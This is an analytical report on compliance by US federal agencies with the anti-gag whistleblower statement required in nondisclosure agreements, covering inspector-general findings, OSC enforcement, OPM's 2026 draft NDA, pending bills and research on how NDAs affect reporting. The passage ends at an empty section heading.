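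This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Twenty-two agreements over almost six years is a small sample, and TIGTA did not explain how it chose them. Most of the signers are contractors, for whom Congress has a separate rule. The IRS had also included the statement in its 2022 agreement with its main union, and the Commissioner emailed all staff about it in July 2023. The forms were defective, but many of the employees who signed them had probably received the same information elsewhere.

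In the most recent case, the NSA Office of the Inspector General found five NDAs that the agency had written itself, none of which had the required text. Four of them, including the forms for test proctors and members of an advisory board, did not mention whistleblowing. The fifth, the Security Agreement that every new employee signs, mentioned some whistleblower protections and cited some statutes.

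New NSA employees sign the agency's own Security Agreement, which lacks the statement, along with SF-312 and Form 4414, which both have the current wording. To get access to certain compartmented programmes later, most staff acknowledge a briefing sheet on a computer, which counts as signing an NDA. The offices that run the programmes write these sheets from a template without the statement. Where the rules call for paper instead, staff sign Form 4414, which has it.

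The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General asked eight of the department's components, including the FBI and the Bureau of Prisons, for their nondisclosure documents. The components identified 89. Three had the full current statement, 19 had the pre-2021 version, which doesn't mention the Office of Special Counsel, and the other 67 had neither. Officials corrected 14 documents during the review.

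Three out of 89 isn't a clean compliance rate, because the components had picked documents that they thought *might* need the statement. The FBI also misunderstood the request at first and sent material that was out of scope. Some of the 67 may never have needed the statement, though the components agreed that other documents did.

The Department of Labor's figure is easier to interpret. The Department's inspector general received 42 documents from seven of its agencies and excluded 14 that another federal agency or a private body had written (DOL OIG, *The Majority of DOL Nondisclosure Agreements Do Not Include Required Anti-Gag Language*, 2025). Of the remaining 28, eight (29%) had the statement.

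The Department of Agriculture did better. USDA OIG's *USDA Compliance With Anti-Gag Provisions* (2024) covers 42 agencies and staff offices, of which 11 had at least one defective document. That share makes the Department look somewhat better than it was, because 22 of the 42 did not use nondisclosure forms or agreements. Of the 20 that had their own forms, 12 used compliant ones. The inspectors also checked the most recent NDA signed by a federal employee in each agency that had one, and found the statement in 12 of 17. None of the four agencies with their own nondisclosure policies had included the statement in them.

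The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, had left the statement off a security form and some NDAs with other federal agencies, according to NRC OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) and the NRC OIG page that tracks its recommendations. The Commission had also never given employees hired before the WPEA the notice of their rights that the law required. It emailed all 1,379 of them on 20 December 2024, nearly 12 years after the WPEA took effect.

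The same inspector general also oversees the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a much smaller agency that advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites. NRC OIG's *Evaluation of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that the NDAs the Board issued between April 2019 and April 2024 met the requirement. The Board's agreements from 2012 to 2019 had been incomplete and inconsistent. NRC OIG recorded only two people who had signed NDAs without the proper text in that period, one of whom had since left the Board.

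Two other bodies came close to full compliance. Peace Corps OIG's *Peace Corps Non-Disclosure Agreements Generally Comply with Anti-Gag Provision Requirements* (2025) also found that the agency's policies needed updating. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, had left the statement out of some NDAs from before 2023 and off its website. It has since corrected both, according to *CFTC fixes whistleblower gaps after OIG review*, an article from the compliance news service GRIP.

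| Agency | Date of report | Documents reviewed | With the required statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | September 2024 | Security form and NDAs with other agencies | Missing from the form and some NDAs |
| Agriculture | October 2024 | Forms of 20 agencies and offices | 12 |
| Agriculture | October 2024 | Latest signed NDA in 17 agencies and offices | 12 |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | October 2024 | NDAs from April 2019 to April 2024 | All |
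| HUD | December 2024 | 2 policies, 2 forms, 13 signed NDAs | 0 |
| Labor | January 2025 | 28 documents | 8 |
| IRS | January 2025 | 22 signed NDAs | 0 (5 had part of it) |
| Peace Corps | June 2025 | NDAs and policies | NDAs generally; policies needed updating |
| Justice | September 2025 | 89 documents | 3 (19 had the older version) |
| NSA | August 2026 | 5 in-house NDAs | 0 |

### Why the results don't combine into one rate

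Adding up the last column would be misleading because HUD OIG counted every signed copy of the same form, whereas DOL OIG asked for only one copy of each standard agreement, however many people had signed it. Under DOL OIG's method, HUD's 17 documents would have counted as four.

The inspectors general also differed in how they treated the older wording. If Justice's inspector general had excused the missing reference to the OSC, as the NSA's did, the count of compliant documents there would have been 22 instead of three. In December 2024, almost four years after Congress added the reference to the OSC, HUD OIG still mistakenly gave the 2012 wording as the required text. This didn't affect its findings, because HUD's documents had neither version.

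Agencies usually chose the documents themselves, and they probably left some out, more often because they didn't know what was in use than to hide bad ones. HUD gave its inspector general one policy. The inspectors found the other, which applied to nearly the whole department, on HUD's public website, and after finishing their fieldwork they found two privacy policies there that they had no time to assess. At the NSA, the inspectors searched the agency's files for words like "nondisclosure" and found five more agreements that implied a duty of secrecy without being labelled as NDAs. None had the required text. At Labor, 14 of the 21 agencies that replied said they had no relevant documents, and DOL OIG describes no search to check those answers. The documents left out may well lack the statement more often than the rest, since an office that has forgotten about a form is unlikely to have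 updated it.

None of the reviews weighted its results by how many people had signed each document. One of Agriculture's eight noncompliant forms, an agreement for staff with access to personal data, had never been used, according to the Department's response, and the agency responsible cancelled it. That form counts as much in the total as one that hundreds of people sign every year. SF-312 has the correct wording and far more signers than a form for test proctors, so the share of signatures that come with the statement is probably a good deal higher than the share of documents that contain it. But some of the defective forms cover contract awards and grant decisions, where an employee might well come across waste or favouritism.

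A missing statement also does not prove that anyone stayed silent. Inspectors general mostly wrote that employees "may" not know their rights or could "potentially" be discouraged. DOL OIG wrote that the statement removes any chilling effect on employees' communications, but it had checked only the wording of documents. HUD OIG said it had not examined the consequences for employees, and the office that used HUD's two forms knew of no case in which anyone had enforced them.

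An agency with a perfect score in the table could still be breaking the separate 2021 ban on NDAs that restrict reporting, because these reviews tested only whether the statement was present.

### Why the statement goes missing

Many officials did not know about the rule. At Agriculture, 10 of the 11 noncompliant agencies and offices were unaware that their documents lacked the statement. The eleventh had relied on guidance from another office, whose own forms were defective. Most agencies agreed to make changes once an inspector general pointed out the problem.

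Ignorance explains only part of this. In July 2013 Labor's assistant secretary for administration sent every agency head in the Department a memorandum about the new requirement. A week later all employees received an email with the wording and an instruction to treat it as part of any NDA they had signed. More than a decade later, 71% of the documents in the review still lacked the wording. DOL OIG recommended sending a new memorandum and a new email, as the Department had done in 2013, and, more usefully, revising every existing template.

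The Labor Department had no list of its NDAs and did not require any office to approve new ones. Its lawyers told the inspector general that they had no formal role in reviewing NDAs and could not account for those that other parts of the Department used. An instruction to fix every form does little good when nobody knows what the forms are or is responsible for checking them. The same problem appears in nearly every detailed review. The NSA could not produce a list of its NDAs and had no office in charge of them. HUD's lawyers reviewed a nondisclosure form only if the office writing it asked for help. The Marshals Service, which is part of Justice, had to search each division's files separately.

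A list would also need a definition of what belongs on it, which Congress never supplied. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General blamed inconsistent interpretations for much of the confusion there and recommended that the Department write guidance on when a document needs the statement. A contract headed "Nondisclosure Agreement" is easy to classify, but the NSA's briefing sheets and unlabelled agreements also bind people to secrecy. It is also easy to miss part of a document. Agriculture's rule on records that departing staff may take with them had the statement in its attached form but not in the regulation itself, and the inspector general held that both needed it.

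Forms shared between agencies are especially easy to overlook. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which controls the mortgage companies' confidential data, required HUD's fair-lending NDA, and the two agencies wrote it together. Some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's defective NDAs were with other agencies. DOL OIG didn't count documents written elsewhere. Each of these choices makes sense alone, but together they can leave a shared form unchecked by either agency, and the employee who signs it gets no notice from either.

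Other documents were correct, or at least lawful, when written. Agriculture last updated its regulation in July 2012, four months before Congress passed the WPEA, and the officials then responsible for it have since left. The 19 older statements at Justice either predate the 2021 amendment or were copied from text that did. OPM made the same mistake in the draft government-wide NDA it published in May 2026. Grassley pointed out that the draft names Congress and inspectors general but not the OSC.

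Correcting a document can take much longer than finding the fault. The IRS corrected two templates within months of the congressional request and a third by October 2024. Agriculture did not expect to finish revising its regulation until March 2026. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff asked for a change to the security form in November 2024, but the revision needed a public notice and approval from the White House budget office, and the new version was not in use until 30 December 2025. Correcting a template also does not change the agreements people have already signed, so Agriculture's Foreign Agricultural Service asked employees who had signed its defective NDA to sign again, and HUD emailed the missing text to its signers.

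Grassley has described the omissions as part of an effort to silence whistleblowers, but the published reviews offer little support for that as a general explanation. The Department of Justice's inspector general did not believe that the components had left the statement out on purpose. Elsewhere, the mix of compliant and noncompliant forms within the same department looks more like neglect. The NSA has the weakest excuse, because its inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had warned it about possible noncompliance after Grassley's 2024 request. The inspector general opened a formal evaluation only after the coordinator checked again and found that the agency had not made the necessary changes.

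## What happens when an agency omits or shortens the statement?

Usually the agency corrects the document and nobody is penalized. Since 2013, the OSC has persuaded agencies to rewrite dozens of policies, forms and emails that lacked the anti-gag statement or conflicted with it. In its published accounts of this work, the OSC does not report disciplining any official for an omission, or winning a ruling that an NDA was unenforceable because the statement was missing.

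In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed a government-wide NDA that contained a shortened statement. OPM could easily add the missing words, but it is harder to say whether even the complete statement would be enough in an agreement that covers most of what an employee learns at work.

### How the OSC corrects agencies

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) had obtained 33 corrective actions under the anti-gag rule by early 2017, about four years after the WPEA took effect, according to its *OSC’s Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law*. Typically, managers had to revise a message to employees so that it stated their right to blow the whistle. *OSC Strongly Enforces the Prohibition Against Employee Gag Orders that Chill Whistleblowing*, from spring 2024, reports more than 25 corrective actions in the previous 12 months.

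That is about three times the earlier yearly rate. But the OSC did not explain what it counts as one corrective action, so rewording a single email may count as much as revising a department's whole set of forms. Even the higher rate is low compared with the number of defective documents inspectors general have found since.

Many of the published cases involve orders from managers rather than signed agreements. At the Defense Commissary Agency, which runs grocery stores on military bases, an official told all employees to take "any and all" workplace issues to their supervisor and forbade them to contact upper management except through the chain of command. The OSC told the agency that this policy violated the anti-gag rule, and the agency agreed to withdraw and revise it. At the Department of Homeland Security, a supervisor told his staff by email not to communicate with the inspector general's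 auditors, because "We need to have one voice." The department sent a new email that included the required text and made clear that staff could talk to the inspector general directly.

In two cases the OSC also got a punishment reversed. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had reprimanded an employee for the way he questioned its practices. The OSC found that the reprimand letter lacked the statement and improperly punished him for not using official channels, and the VA rescinded the letter. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had disciplined two of its police officers for telling a Justice Department investigator about a supervisor's alleged misconduct. FEMA relied on a directive that let employees report certain kinds of misconduct only to the Homeland Security inspector general. The agency agreed to revise the directive, and the OSC got the discipline reversed.

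The OSC found some defective NDAs by accident. An engineer at the Energy Department's Hanford Site, a former plutonium plant in Washington State, had reported that a contractor's poor work was endangering the public and driving up costs. While investigating, the OSC learned that employees on certain projects had to sign NDAs, many of which lacked the statement. The department agreed to notify everyone subject to the NDAs.

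The best-documented correction began after the chief immigration judge emailed judges on 15 February 2024 to remind them of a policy that required approval before they spoke publicly. On 8 March Senator Grassley complained to the Justice Department's inspector general. By 3 April the head of the OSC, Dellinger (2024), had told Grassley that the immigration courts' office had added the statement to the policy and posted the new version on its intranet. The office had also emailed all its employees to say that the February message was not meant to restrict protected disclosures, and had agreed to let the OSC train its staff.

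That was quick, but Dellinger did not report that the office had dropped the approval requirement itself, and the judges' association was still fighting it in court two years later. The change gave judges clearer notice of their right to tell Congress about wrongdoing, but they still needed permission to give a lecture on immigration law.

### Why nobody pays a penalty

The OSC did not report in either release that it had sought the discipline the WPEA allows for managers who use a defective NDA. It may have disciplined someone without announcing it, though it would probably have mentioned that in a release about how strongly it enforces the rule.

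There are sensible reasons for this restraint. Most managers who omit the statement seem not to have known about it, and an agency will fix a form faster if no one has to dispute the omission to protect their career. But a manager who knows about the rule has little to fear from ignoring it, since the likely consequence is an instruction to rewrite the document.

The closest example of a financial penalty for omitting the statement came under a different law. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, decided that HUD had improperly paid part of the salaries of officials who stopped a regional director from communicating with Congress. HUD began trying to recover the money in 2017, after Grassley wrote to the department. He describes this as enforcement of his anti-gag law, but the auditors applied section 713 of a 2012 spending law, which concerns blocking contact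 with Congress. The case shows that a spending ban can cost officials money, but not that leaving the statement out of a form ever has.

### Who runs the OSC

Only the OSC can pursue a complaint about the form alone, so it matters who runs the office and how secure that person's job is. President Trump fired Dellinger in February 2025 and named Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, as acting head (Government Executive, *Ethics and whistleblower officials fired by Trump*, 2025). Less than a year earlier, the OSC had publicised its correction of the Department of Veterans Affairs. A federal judge briefly reinstated Dellinger, but he left after a legal fight.

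The next acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative. He assigned the work to Charles Baldis, a former Senate staffer, according to FedManager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume*. The president's first choice for permanent head, Paul Ingrassia, lost the nomination in October 2025 after lawmakers objected to his past statements. The president nominated Baldis in May 2026, and the Office of Special Counsel announced his Senate confirmation on 7 August in *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026).

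Baldis once worked for Grassley on the Senate Judiciary Committee, so he probably knows the anti-gag rule better than most potential appointees. His confirmation also meant that the president's trade negotiator no longer headed the agency that investigates complaints against the president's own departments. But what happened to Dellinger gives Baldis a reason to be careful about challenging a policy the president wants.

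The MSPB, which would rule on any case the OSC brought, has two Republican members and an empty third seat, according to FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*. The president fired Cathy Harris, a Democratic member, in 2025.

It is unclear whether any of this has weakened enforcement of the anti-gag rule, because both of the OSC's counts of corrective actions predate Dellinger's removal.

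### The draft NDA for the whole government

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) published its proposal on 27 May 2026 and took comments until 26 June. The notice describes an optional nondisclosure form that agencies could give to both new hires and current employees. Job advertisements would mention the requirement to sign, and the signed form would stay in the employee's electronic personnel file. The press release, *OPM Prepares NDA for Federal Employees Handling Sensitive Information*, describes a narrower group of signers, those whose duties involve routine access to sensitive systems or protected information.

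The draft covers "Confidential Government Information", which OPM defines as all non-public, confidential or proprietary information. The examples include internal agency operations, personnel matters, procurement and "pre-decisional or deliberative" material, meaning papers officials write before reaching a decision. In the notice, the definition ends "and should not be disclosed under applicable law". If that phrase limits the whole definition, the form covers only what is already secret. If it limits only the last example, as the grammar suggests, the form covers nearly all of an agency's unpublished information.

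Federal News Network's *Trump administration pushes governmentwide NDA for federal employees* (2026) reports that employees could use this information only for official duties and would have to promptly report any unauthorised disclosure by others that they knew of or suspected. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group that commented on the draft with other organisations, quotes section 1(d) as forbidding disclosures unless they are "authorized by law, rule, regulation, and applicable Agency policies and procedures".

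The Miami Herald reported from the draft that a breach could lead to discipline, dismissal, a ban on future federal jobs and contract work, and civil and criminal penalties. An agency could also ask a court to stop an actual or threatened breach without proving damage. The promise would last for five years after an employee left the government, and during that time the former employee would need written permission from an authorised official to disclose covered information.

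Section 3 of the form includes the statement Congress requires about whistleblowers, except for the name of the OSC, the office that enforces the anti-gag rule. If OPM issued the form unchanged, agencies that used it would violate the spending-law rider and, where it applies, § 2302(b)(13).

OPM had not decided what should happen to people who refuse to sign. In the notice, it asked the public what agencies should do about them and whether the form made clear if signing was voluntary.

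### The new dismissal rules

The draft gains force from a separate change to the rules on suitability, the term the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) uses for whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for federal employment. In February 2025 the president ordered OPM to revise those rules to cover, among other things, refusal to certify compliance with nondisclosure obligations. The final version took effect on 30 July 2026. According to *Suitability Executive Agent*, OPM's page of guidance for agencies, failure to comply with nondisclosure obligations is now an explicit example of unsuitable conduct. OPM can remove employees for conduct after they were hired and bar them from jobs across the government.

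In the same guidance, OPM told agencies that this does not cover disclosures protected by law, and that they must substantiate a case before referring it. Those are real limits, but someone has to decide whether a disclosure was protected. Since 2 September 2026, OPM has heard appeals in suitability cases instead of the MSPB. An employee facing ordinary dismissal can argue to the MSPB that the agency was enforcing an unlawful NDA. An employee removed on suitability grounds would presumably have to make that argument to OPM, which wrote the form.

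### What OPM and its critics want

OPM argues that the form creates no new restrictions. Employees already have duties under ethics rules, records rules and laws such as the Privacy Act. The form would give agencies a standard way to have employees acknowledge those duties, while preserving their right to make protected disclosures. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, compared it to the confidentiality agreements that private companies routinely require of staff who handle sensitive data.

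OPM's examples of harmful leaks included federal employees revealing planned immigration raids, telling reporters about the US raid on Venezuela before it happened, and releasing the personal details of about 4,500 employees of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The government hardly needs a new form to punish these serious leaks. Plans for a secret military raid are presumably classified and so already fall under SF-312, and the Privacy Act protects personal records. The form would add more in OPM's other examples, which involved leaked drafts and internal comments. Two of the news stories OPM cited for these were about its own proposals, one to overhaul performance management and the other to widen its power to fire people.

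The claim that the form only records existing duties is also doubtful. In the main text of its notice, OPM wrote that the ethics rules prohibit unauthorised disclosure of non-public information, but in a footnote it described them more narrowly, as barring employees from using such information for private gain. Protect Democracy reviewed the laws listed in the draft's appendix and found that each protects a particular kind of information, such as tax returns or census answers. None requires permission to disclose non-public information in general. In the notice, OPM cited no existing law that obliges employees to report suspected leaks by colleagues, or that binds former staff for five years.

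In his comment of 8 June, Grassley asked OPM to revise the draft rather than withdraw it. He agreed that leaks which endanger soldiers or law enforcement officers are unacceptable, but said that legally protected disclosures are not leaks. He asked OPM to add the OSC immediately and to move the statement from section 3 to the end of the form, beside the signature, as in other standard government NDAs. He argued that this placement would reassure employees that they were not signing away their rights.

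Most of the organised opposition wanted the entire NDA plan withdrawn. OPM received more than 30,000 comments, according to *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026). AFGE and AFSCME (2026), two large public employee unions, wrote that fear and confusion would lead employees to hold back even lawful disclosures, and that the form would interfere with the unions' work for their members. AFGE's president, Everett Kelley, predicted that OPM would press agencies to make the form mandatory and then fire people who refused to sign.

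Nineteen senators, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them, also asked for withdrawal in a letter from the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). They cited a 2025 survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, in which fewer than a quarter of federal employees felt confident that they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. In OPM's 2024 survey, nearly 75% agreed that they could report one without fear of reprisal. Confidence may well have fallen sharply in that year, but the two organisations worded their questions differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

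### Can a correct statement cure a broad NDA?

Grassley's two changes would bring the draft's statement into line with the law, but several critics said this would not be enough. "A carve out is not the point," wrote the National Whistleblower Center (2026), which represents whistleblowers and campaigns for them. Protect Democracy argued that the form's assurances about whistleblowing are incompatible with its requirement that every disclosure be authorised.

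The complete statement has more legal effect than these critics allow. Existing law would take priority over the agreement, so an employee who tells an inspector general about a rigged contract has not broken an enforceable promise, however broad the promise looks. Protect Democracy's charge that the draft prohibits all disclosures on its face, including those by whistleblowers, also goes too far, because section 1(d) permits disclosures that the law authorises. The section's weakness is the word "and", which, read literally, requires a disclosure to satisfy agency procedures as well as the law. An agency could write a procedure that requires a supervisor's approval.

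An agency could not remove an employee's statutory protection by omitting or shortening the statement. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the government had fired an air marshal for telling a reporter about plans to cut security on some flights. An agency regulation prohibited the disclosure, but the Supreme Court held that this did not take away his whistleblower protection, because a regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. Since a regulation cannot remove that protection, an OPM form is very unlikely to do so.

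The critics have a stronger case about what the statement leaves out. The whistleblower law protects an employee who gives a journalist unclassified evidence of gross waste, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure, whereas the draft forbids disclosing anything non-public unless something authorises it. The full statement preserves the right to go to the journalist, but only through the words "any other whistleblower protection", from which a nervous employee would learn very little. The National Whistleblower Center says the draft is unlawful because it does not mention the press. The statement Congress requires does not mention the press either, so that complaint is really about Congress's wording.

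Much lawful speech is unrelated to whistleblowing, and the statement does not protect it. The statement preserves only rights that come from a "statute or Executive order" on four subjects, which leaves out public employees' free-speech rights under the First Amendment. Suppose an employee of a benefits office tells a local newspaper that the phones go unanswered because half the staff have left. That may be of great public interest without being evidence of lawbreaking or gross mismanagement. The First Amendment may protect the employee's comment, but the draft would forbid it, and even a perfect anti-gag statement would not change that.

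| Disclosure of unclassified information | Position under existing law | Effect of adding the full statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of waste, to an inspector general | Protected | Preserves the right by name |
| Evidence of lawbreaking, to the OSC | Protected | Preserves the right by name; the draft leaves out the OSC |
| Evidence of gross waste, to a journalist | Protected unless a statute specifically forbids it | Preserves the right only through a general phrase |
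| Staff shortages, to a journalist, with no evidence of wrongdoing | The First Amendment may protect it | None |
| Office working conditions, to a union | Labour law may protect it | None, unless it is also whistleblowing |

Congress has treated the statement as insufficient, since its 2021 ban on NDAs that restrict reporting applies even when they contain the statement.

Critics also argue that many employees will never read the underlying laws and will weigh a general assurance against a specific threat of dismissal. Blurred lines weaken protections "regardless of what rights employees retain on paper", according to a letter to OPM from the Office of Representative Krishnamoorthi. Protect Democracy noted that the form warns that false certifications may be a crime, and that OPM has not made clear that signers are promising only about the future. Someone who had already gone to a reporter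 might worry that, by signing, they would be falsely certifying that they had kept quiet.

This is plausible, but it relies on prediction. OPM has not yet used the form, and nobody has compared how employees respond to a broad NDA that includes the statement with how they respond to a narrow NDA.

A complete statement would therefore fix the draft's technical violation and give an employee who reports to an official watchdog a good legal defence, but it would leave the definition as broad as before. Protect Democracy's request to OPM, should it refuse to withdraw the form, would do more. It asked OPM to list the specific categories of information for which the law requires authorisation, and to state plainly that employees need no permission before going to Congress, inspectors general, the OSC, unions, courts or other lawful recipients.

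### The bills in Congress

Two House Democrats from Virginia, Eugene Vindman and Suhas Subramanyam, introduced the Federal Worker Protection Act on 31 August 2026. The bill would require every NDA to have a notice of whistleblower rights next to each signature line, according to Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026). This requirement goes further than Grassley's request about placement. If an agency punished an employee under an NDA for a protected disclosure, the employee could sue the agency in federal district court without first going through the OSC and the MSPB. Allen Shoikhetbrod, an employment lawyer, told Government Executive that a judge could then award damages or void an NDA that broke the rules.

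Agencies would also need approval before using an NDA. According to FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions*, the OSC would have 60 days to review each template and would keep a public register of them, and an independent inspector general would have to certify the agreement. The register would help the many agencies that have no list of their NDAs. Advance approval is riskier, because it would add a large workload to an office that has reported a few dozen corrections in a good year, and would rely on that office to reject forms that the president's appointees want. The right to sue would matter most when the OSC failed to act.

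In the second week of November, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Greg Landsman of Ohio, also Democrats, introduced a simpler bill. *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that the bill would bar the administration from spending federal money to finalise or implement OPM's NDA. Congress also used a funding ban against the secrecy forms in 1987. The new ban would stop OPM's form but would not specify what a lawful form should contain, and agencies could keep using the defective NDAs they already have.

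Grassley's *Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026* would extend the rule to government corporations, but that extension would not change OPM's draft or employees' remedies.

Vindman and Subramanyam's bill went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Any of the three bills not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. OPM's NDA was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. OPM has said that it will consider the comments before finalising the text, and that it then plans to send the form to the General Services Administration, which would issue it as an official government form.

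## Does telling people about their right to report change what they do?

Telling people about their right to report probably changes what some of them do, though no published study appears to have tested the federal anti-gag statement. The closest studies, which looked at other contract terms, changes in state law and other kinds of notice, found that people responded to timely reminders and to visible changes in the rules. There is less reason to expect much effect from a paragraph that employees see once, on the day they sign.

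The statement can increase reporting only if four things are true. Employees must read the agreement or at least have some idea of what it says. They must think it forbids reports that the law allows. Some of them must stay silent because of that belief, and not only because they fear for their jobs or expect a report to change nothing. They must also be willing to report once the statement has corrected the belief.

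### Reading the agreement

The best evidence on whether people read their contracts comes from a field experiment on noncompete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with a finance company to make about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Some contracts had no noncompete. Others had one on page seven, a typical place for it. For a third group, the company mentioned the clause in its first message, put it on the first page and asked for an extra signature. Every contract also included an NDA, and the researchers recorded how long each recruiter spent on each page.

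Half of the recruiters who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Recruiters with this version accepted the job about as often as those whose contract had no such clause. Recruiters who got the prominent version were 15% less likely to accept than those with no clause. The job was a single paid hour of screening résumés, so recruiters had little reason to study the contract. Someone joining an AI company with valuable shares at stake would probably read more carefully.

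A competitor then offered the recruiters work. At first the noncompete had no detectable effect on whether they accepted, even when the clause was prominent. Then the first company sent an exit message reminding them of their obligations. After that, moves to the competitor fell by 36% among people with the prominent clause and by 52% among those with the hidden one. The clause had an effect even in states where courts would not enforce it. The reminder was not randomised, but the timing suggests that it mattered a great deal.

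If NDAs work in a similar way, an employee may forget the agreement until somebody invokes it, and by then she will have forgotten the statement too. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, give the example of Pariss Athena, who described on a podcast the racism she had experienced at a large technology company. She had forgotten that she was under an NDA, and almost immediately after the episode came out she asked the host to take it down. They also quote an employment lawyer who advises companies to send a "strong letter" about confidentiality to employees who post bad reviews.

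This supports the OSC's position that a manager's email about secrecy needs the statement as much as a contract does. It also suggests that putting the statement beside the signature, as Senator Grassley requested, would help only partly. An employee may sign years before she sees anything worth reporting, so it is at least as important to include the statement in exit papers and reminder letters.

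### Misjudging what it forbids

People tend to assume that a clause they have signed is binding. Prescott and Starr (2024) studied this for noncompetes in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*. Employees' beliefs had very little to do with the law where they lived. According to *Perceptions and Reality* (2023), Daniel Barnhizer's review of a draft of the paper on the legal website Jotwell, about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes correctly believed they were enforceable, and about 70% in states that don't wrongly believed the same.

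Employers were partly responsible for this mistaken belief. Among employees with a job offer from a competitor, employers reminded 71% of those with an unenforceable noncompete about it, compared with about a third of similar employees elsewhere. The mistake also tends to last, because employees who wrongly thought they were bound put less effort into looking for work at competitors, who might have corrected them. Someone who thinks her NDA forbids her to call a regulator is in much the same position, because she never talks to the regulator, who could tell her otherwise.

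Noncompetes are an imperfect comparison for NDAs. Where a state refuses to enforce noncompetes, the whole clause usually has no legal effect, while most of an NDA is valid and the exceptions depend on what the employee discloses and to whom. That makes the law on NDAs harder to guess. On the other hand, many people presumably know that no contract can stop them from reporting a serious crime to the police. We therefore can't infer from the figures on noncompetes how many employees think an NDA bars a report to an inspector general.

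### Staying silent because of the contract

The strongest evidence that NDAs keep people quiet comes from three state laws. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's law covers only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Sockin and colleagues examined how employees' reviews of their employers changed after the laws, using about 3.65 million posted on the website Glassdoor from January 2015 to June 2021.

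The three states passed other measures against workplace harassment at about the same time, so simply comparing them with other states could be misleading. The researchers used a survey of 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each industry. The estimates ranged from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The researchers checked whether reviews changed more in industries where NDAs were more common, then compared that difference with the same difference in states that had not changed their laws.

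For an industry with average use of NDAs, ratings fell by about 5%, or 0.16 of a star on a five-star scale. One-star reviews became 16% more common. The section on an employer's drawbacks grew by about 8%, while the section on its good points did not. Mentions of harassment rose by 22%, from a low base of about 1.9% of reviews. People who left negative reviews were also 23% less likely to hide their job titles. The final version of the paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, has similar results. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

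This is good evidence that broad NDAs suppress lawful criticism. It is much weaker evidence for the anti-gag statement, because the states did more than inform people. They made the restrictions unenforceable and protected employees against retaliation for speaking, and the federal statement does neither.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of awareness by counting news articles about NDAs in each state and month. Coverage peaked in the year before the laws took effect. When they accounted for two years of coverage, the laws' effect on ratings shrank by 20% and their effect on hidden job titles by 27%, so publicity may explain about that much of the change. The rest could come from employers rewriting their contracts or no longer enforcing them, from word of mouth, or from less fear of retaliation.

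Posting a Glassdoor review is also very different from reporting to a watchdog. The 2022 version of the paper includes two results on official complaints, but both are weak. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% after the laws changed. But the data do not include the industry, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the NDA rules from that of the other harassment laws. The rise for women alone was 16% and not statistically significant.

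The estimate for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, was a 43% rise in inspections prompted by complaints. That was not statistically significant either, and the Covid-19 pandemic gave workers many new reasons to complain. The abstract of the published version, *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, presents only the reviews as evidence.

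*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found significantly more news about affected companies after states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct. Most of the increase came from articles about legal problems and social responsibility, and coverage became more negative in tone. The effect was concentrated in companies with many employees and a high media profile, which describes Google and Meta better than a small AI start-up.

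### Reporting once corrected

Prescott and Starr tested the effect of telling employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information made a difference, and Barnhizer took this as a hopeful sign that education could make people with void clauses more willing to look for other work, though willingness is easier to change than behaviour. Some people may also comply with a clause they know to be void, because they dislike breaking a promise or worry about their reputation. Information about the law would not remove either motive.

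The best evidence on actual reports comes from a study of OSHA's press releases. The agency used a cutoff to decide which safety violations to publicise, so chance largely determined whether a case near the cutoff got a press release. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) compared otherwise similar cases with and without press releases. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

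The effect was stronger when the press release highlighted OSHA's whistleblowing programme or described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported. This suggests that people respond to learning that they can report and where. But the press release also showed that the regulator punishes companies for violations, so readers learned that reporting might achieve something, which no anti-gag statement can promise. The effect was also larger in counties with stronger protections for employees, so a notice seems to work best where employees' rights give them real protection.

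### Fear, futility and doubts about proof

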